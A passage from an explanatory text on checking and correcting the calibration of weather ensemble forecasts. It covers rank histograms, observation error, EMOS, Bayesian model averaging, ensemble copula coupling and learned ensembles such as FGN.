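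Errors in the observations also produce a U shape. A buoy's reading differs from the actual wave height, so it can fall outside an ensemble that contained the truth. If the observation error is as large as the ensemble's spread, 95% intervals from a perfect ensemble will contain only 83% of the readings. Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) note in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability* that the error and the spread are similar in size for one-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

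Observation error can make an ensemble look narrower than it is. One remedy is to add random noise to each member, with the same standard deviation as the observation error, before ranking the observation among the members. This was tested on ECMWF's wave forecasts, which had 51 members, so 3.8% of observations should have fallen outside the ensemble's range. For wave height three days ahead, more than 25% did. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 12% of the wave height reduced this to less than 10%, so observation error explained most of the excess, but the ensemble was still too narrow. This result depends on the 12% estimate of observation error, because an overestimate would hide a real lack of spread.

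Many centres check forecasts against an analysis, their own best estimate of what the weather was, rather than against raw observations. ECMWF placed its ensemble's starting conditions symmetrically around the analysis, so the analysis was always in the middle of the ensemble at the start of the forecast. Saetra and colleagues think this may make the ensemble look better than it is for about the first day.

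A flat rank histogram can mislead too. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, construct an ensemble whose members depart too far from the seasonal average. Each member has variance 4, in units where the actual weather has variance 1, yet spread equals error and the histogram is flat. If such an ensemble is very large, its 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of outcomes overall. They cover 98% when the ensemble mean is 3 units from the seasonal average, but only 9% when it is 4 units away. Nearly all the misses fall on the few days with the most extreme forecasts.

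They also rework an older example in which the usual response to a U shape makes the forecast worse. The members again vary twice as much as the weather, but their correlation with the outcome is now 0.9, the same as their correlation with one another. The ensemble variance is 0.4 and the mean squared error is 1, so 95% intervals cover about 78% of outcomes. Adding noise to the members until spread equals error restores 95% coverage, with intervals that extend 1.96 either side. The right correction is to halve each member's departure from the seasonal average, which reduces the spread but also restores 95% coverage, with intervals that extend only 0.62 either side.

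Dirkson and Buehner examined two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble. After they removed the average bias, spread matched error over the southeastern United States and the histogram was roughly flat. But the forecasts varied too much over time and gave too high a probability to the hottest days. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately at each place whether forecasts and outcomes have the same long-run mean, whether they have the same long-run variance, and whether members correlate with the outcome as strongly as with one another.

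### Ensemble model output statistics

Statistical post-processing uses past errors to correct an ensemble without changing the weather model. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the members $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with a normal distribution:

$$y\sim N\big(a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_mx_m,\;\; c+dS^2\big).$$

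If the members are interchangeable, one coefficient on their mean is enough, giving $a+b\bar x$. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ correct bias, including the exaggerated departures in the last example, where $b$ would be 0.5. The constant $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks, and $d$ determines how much the interval widens as the members spread apart.

1. Collect the forecasts and matching observations from the most recent 40 days.
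2. Find the coefficients that give the lowest average score on those days.
3. Insert today's members into the formula and read the interval from the resulting normal distribution.
4. Tomorrow, move the 40-day window forward and fit again.

The score in step 2 is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz ,$$

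where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. The weighted interval score approximates it when there are many intervals. Gneiting and colleagues also tried maximum likelihood, which penalises extreme misses much more heavily. It gave wider intervals, and for temperature these covered 72.7% of outcomes at a nominal level of 66.7%.

They tested the method on the University of Washington's two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. With five members, the natural comparison is at the 66.7% level:

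| Forecast | Pressure: coverage | Pressure: average width | Temperature: coverage | Temperature: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.9 mb | 28.7% | 2.6 °C |
| Range after correcting each member's bias | 40.7% | 2.8 mb | 31.1% | 2.4 °C |
| Ensemble model output statistics | 65.9% | 4.7 mb | 68.6% | 5.4 °C |

Correcting bias alone made pressure coverage worse because it pulled the members closer together. The full method restored coverage for temperature by roughly doubling the width of the intervals. For pressure, the intervals were only 20% wider on average, and in 28% of cases they were narrower than the ensemble's range.

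For pressure, the fitted value of $d$ was mostly close to zero, so disagreement among the members had little effect on the intervals, which were similar in width every day. The ensemble's small size may be the reason, since even a perfect five-member ensemble can have a shallow slope. Some members were also near copies of one another. When Gneiting and colleagues required the weights $b_k$ to be non-negative, which removed two of the five members, $d$ was mostly above zero, although the forecasts were no better.

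### Bayesian model averaging

Raftery and colleagues gave the same ensemble a different treatment. They place a normal distribution around each member's bias-corrected forecast, $\mu_k$, and average the distributions with weights $w_k$. Each weight is the estimated probability that member $k$ is the best of the set. The variance of the mixture has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement among members}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{error of the best member}},$$

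where $\bar\mu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$. A raw ensemble has only the first part. This explains how its spread can rise and fall with the size of the errors and still be too small.

A mixture can also have two peaks. In a forecast for Packwood, Washington, in June 2000, two members predicted about 11 °C and the other three between 17 and 19 °C. The observed temperature was about 19.5 °C, outside the ensemble's range but inside the mixture's 90% interval. Ensemble model output statistics would have produced a single peak, possibly between the two groups of predictions.

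Across all temperature forecasts, Bayesian model averaging raised the coverage of 66.7% intervals from 28.7% to 66.9% and their average width from 2.5 to 5.3 °C. Its 90% intervals covered 90.0% of observations. Coverage matched the nominal levels this closely partly because Raftery and colleagues chose the 25-day fitting window after comparing the coverage of several windows on the same days they used for the final evaluation. Model averaging and ensemble model output statistics had nearly identical CRPS for temperature, 1.62 and 1.61.

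The method is only partly Bayesian, despite its name, because Raftery and colleagues estimate the weights by maximum likelihood and then treat them as exact. The intervals therefore leave out parameter uncertainty. This omission probably matters little with thousands of observations in the window, but it could matter for a single station.

### A harder test: visibility

*Statistical post-processing of visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) reports more recent results from EUPPBench, a public benchmark of ECMWF forecasts. The raw ensemble's 90% intervals for visibility in 2018 covered 22% of observations at the shortest lead times and 51% at the longest. Coverage improved with lead time, probably because the ensemble members had more time to diverge.

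*Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts* (2023) uses the same data and a nominal level of 96.2%, the coverage that the range of 52 members should have. The raw ensemble's coverage never reached 60%. Bayesian model averaging came within 1.8 percentage points of the nominal level on average, and the best version of the paper's own method came within 0.7. But climatology, which forecasts from past observations alone, was also within 0.7 points. In the other visibility study, climatology scored better overall than two of the six post-processing methods, both fitted to a whole region at once. Post-processing makes good coverage fairly easy to achieve, so methods should be compared by how narrow their intervals are at that coverage.

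Forty days of data contain few fogs or storms, so weather centres also run their current model on past dates to get a long record of its errors. According to *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024), EUPPBench has 4,180 such reforecasts from 1997 to 2017, each with 11 members, while the daily forecasts have 51. A method fitted to the reforecasts must allow for this difference. In the earlier example with normal members, the slope fitted to 11 members would be 0.5, but the right value for 51 is 0.83. Using 0.5 would make the intervals too wide on predictable days and too narrow on unpredictable ones.

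### Putting the sites back together

Both methods correct one site at a time, so they provide no joint forecast for several sites. A flood forecaster needs the total rainfall over a river basin, and treating the sites as independent makes intervals for the total too narrow, as in the soil survey.

The raw ensemble still contains information about this dependence, because each member is a physically consistent map: if a storm takes a northerly track in one member, every northern site in that member is wet. Ensemble copula coupling, which Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, describe, transfers the pattern to the corrected forecasts. The analyst

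1. post-processes each site separately,
2. takes $m$ values from each corrected distribution, for instance its quantiles at $1/(m+1),\dots,m/(m+1)$, and
3. rearranges the values at each site into the same rank order as the raw members.

Suppose three members predict temperatures at two sites. After correction, the values are 9, 12 and 15 °C at site A, and 6, 10 and 14 °C at site B. The raw ranks determine which values belong together:

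| Member | Raw A | Raw B | Corrected A | Corrected B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 10 |

Member 2 was the warmest at both sites, so it gets the highest corrected value at each. Reordering doesn't change the values, so each site keeps its corrected distribution. The two-site average now ranges from 7.5 to 14.5 °C. A random pairing could have matched 14 with 9 and 6 with 15, which would have removed most of that range.

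The method copies the raw ensemble's dependence even when that dependence is wrong. If the model makes storms too large, the corrected forecasts for distant sites will be too similar. The Schaake shuffle avoids this by taking the rank order from past observations, but it does not use what the current forecast shows about the storm.

Rank histograms for single sites cannot detect such errors. Hamill points out that they can all be flat while the histogram for a combination of sites is not. *Assessing the calibration of high-dimensional ensemble forecasts using rank histograms* (2013) describes one way to check many sites together. At each site, the analyst ranks the observation and the ensemble members together. The analyst then averages each one's ranks over the sites and ranks the observation's average among the members' averages. If the ensemble's sites vary too independently, the members'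 averages cluster in the middle and the observation's average often ranks first or last, which makes the histogram U-shaped. Too little spread at the individual sites can also produce a U shape, so the analyst should check the single-site histograms first.

### Ensembles from neural networks

Neural networks trained on decades of past weather now produce ensembles as well, and their developers can train them to have the right spread. Google DeepMind's FGN is one such model. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, train it by generating two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for each past case and minimising

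$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12|x_1-x_2| ,$$

averaged over places and weather variables. This is an unbiased estimate of the CRPS. The first term pulls both members towards the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing. With the first term alone, both would settle on the median. With both terms, the average is lowest when the members have the same distribution as the outcome.

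The full ensemble has 56 members, 14 from each of four separately trained networks. Alet and colleagues tested it on forecasts for 2023, a year they had not used in training or design. Its spread–skill ratios were close to 1 at all lead times up to 15 days, while those of its predecessor, GenCast, were slightly further from 1 during the first week. The ensemble's results are stronger evidence than good calibration in training would be, because the networks were trained on forecasts of at most eight six-hour steps, or two days.

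This training score treats each place separately, so it doesn't penalise a wrong correlation between two places. Any dependence between places has to come from the network's design. Each member's random variation at a given step comes from 32 random numbers, which the network applies everywhere on the globe to produce about 87 million values. The network can't easily vary London and Paris independently, so a change in the random numbers tends to shift whole weather systems. GenCast, by contrast, learns to generate the complete weather map, including the dependence between places. Alet and colleagues nevertheless found that FGN had the better joint structure in most of the cases they examined, and that its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were significantly more accurate. These comparisons don't establish whether FGN's intervals for regional totals have the right coverage, which needs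 a direct check on those totals.

ECMWF trained a learned ensemble with a similar score. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that, for the height of the 500 hPa surface in the northern mid-latitudes, the learned ensemble's spread matched its error less well than in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Training with a score that rewards the right spread therefore doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will have it.

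The FGN results come from comparisons with ECMWF's analyses, which are smoother than readings from individual weather stations. Anyone who needs intervals for station readings will probably still have to post-process the forecasts.

A spread–skill ratio of 1 for the whole globe can also hide local errors, just as good overall coverage can. *Xaurora* (2026), a paper on another learned ensemble, therefore compares spread with error separately in 14 bins of grid points. The points are grouped by their spread relative to the average for the same forecast, from less than an eighth of that average to more than eight times it. The ensemble is overconfident in bins where the error exceeds the spread.
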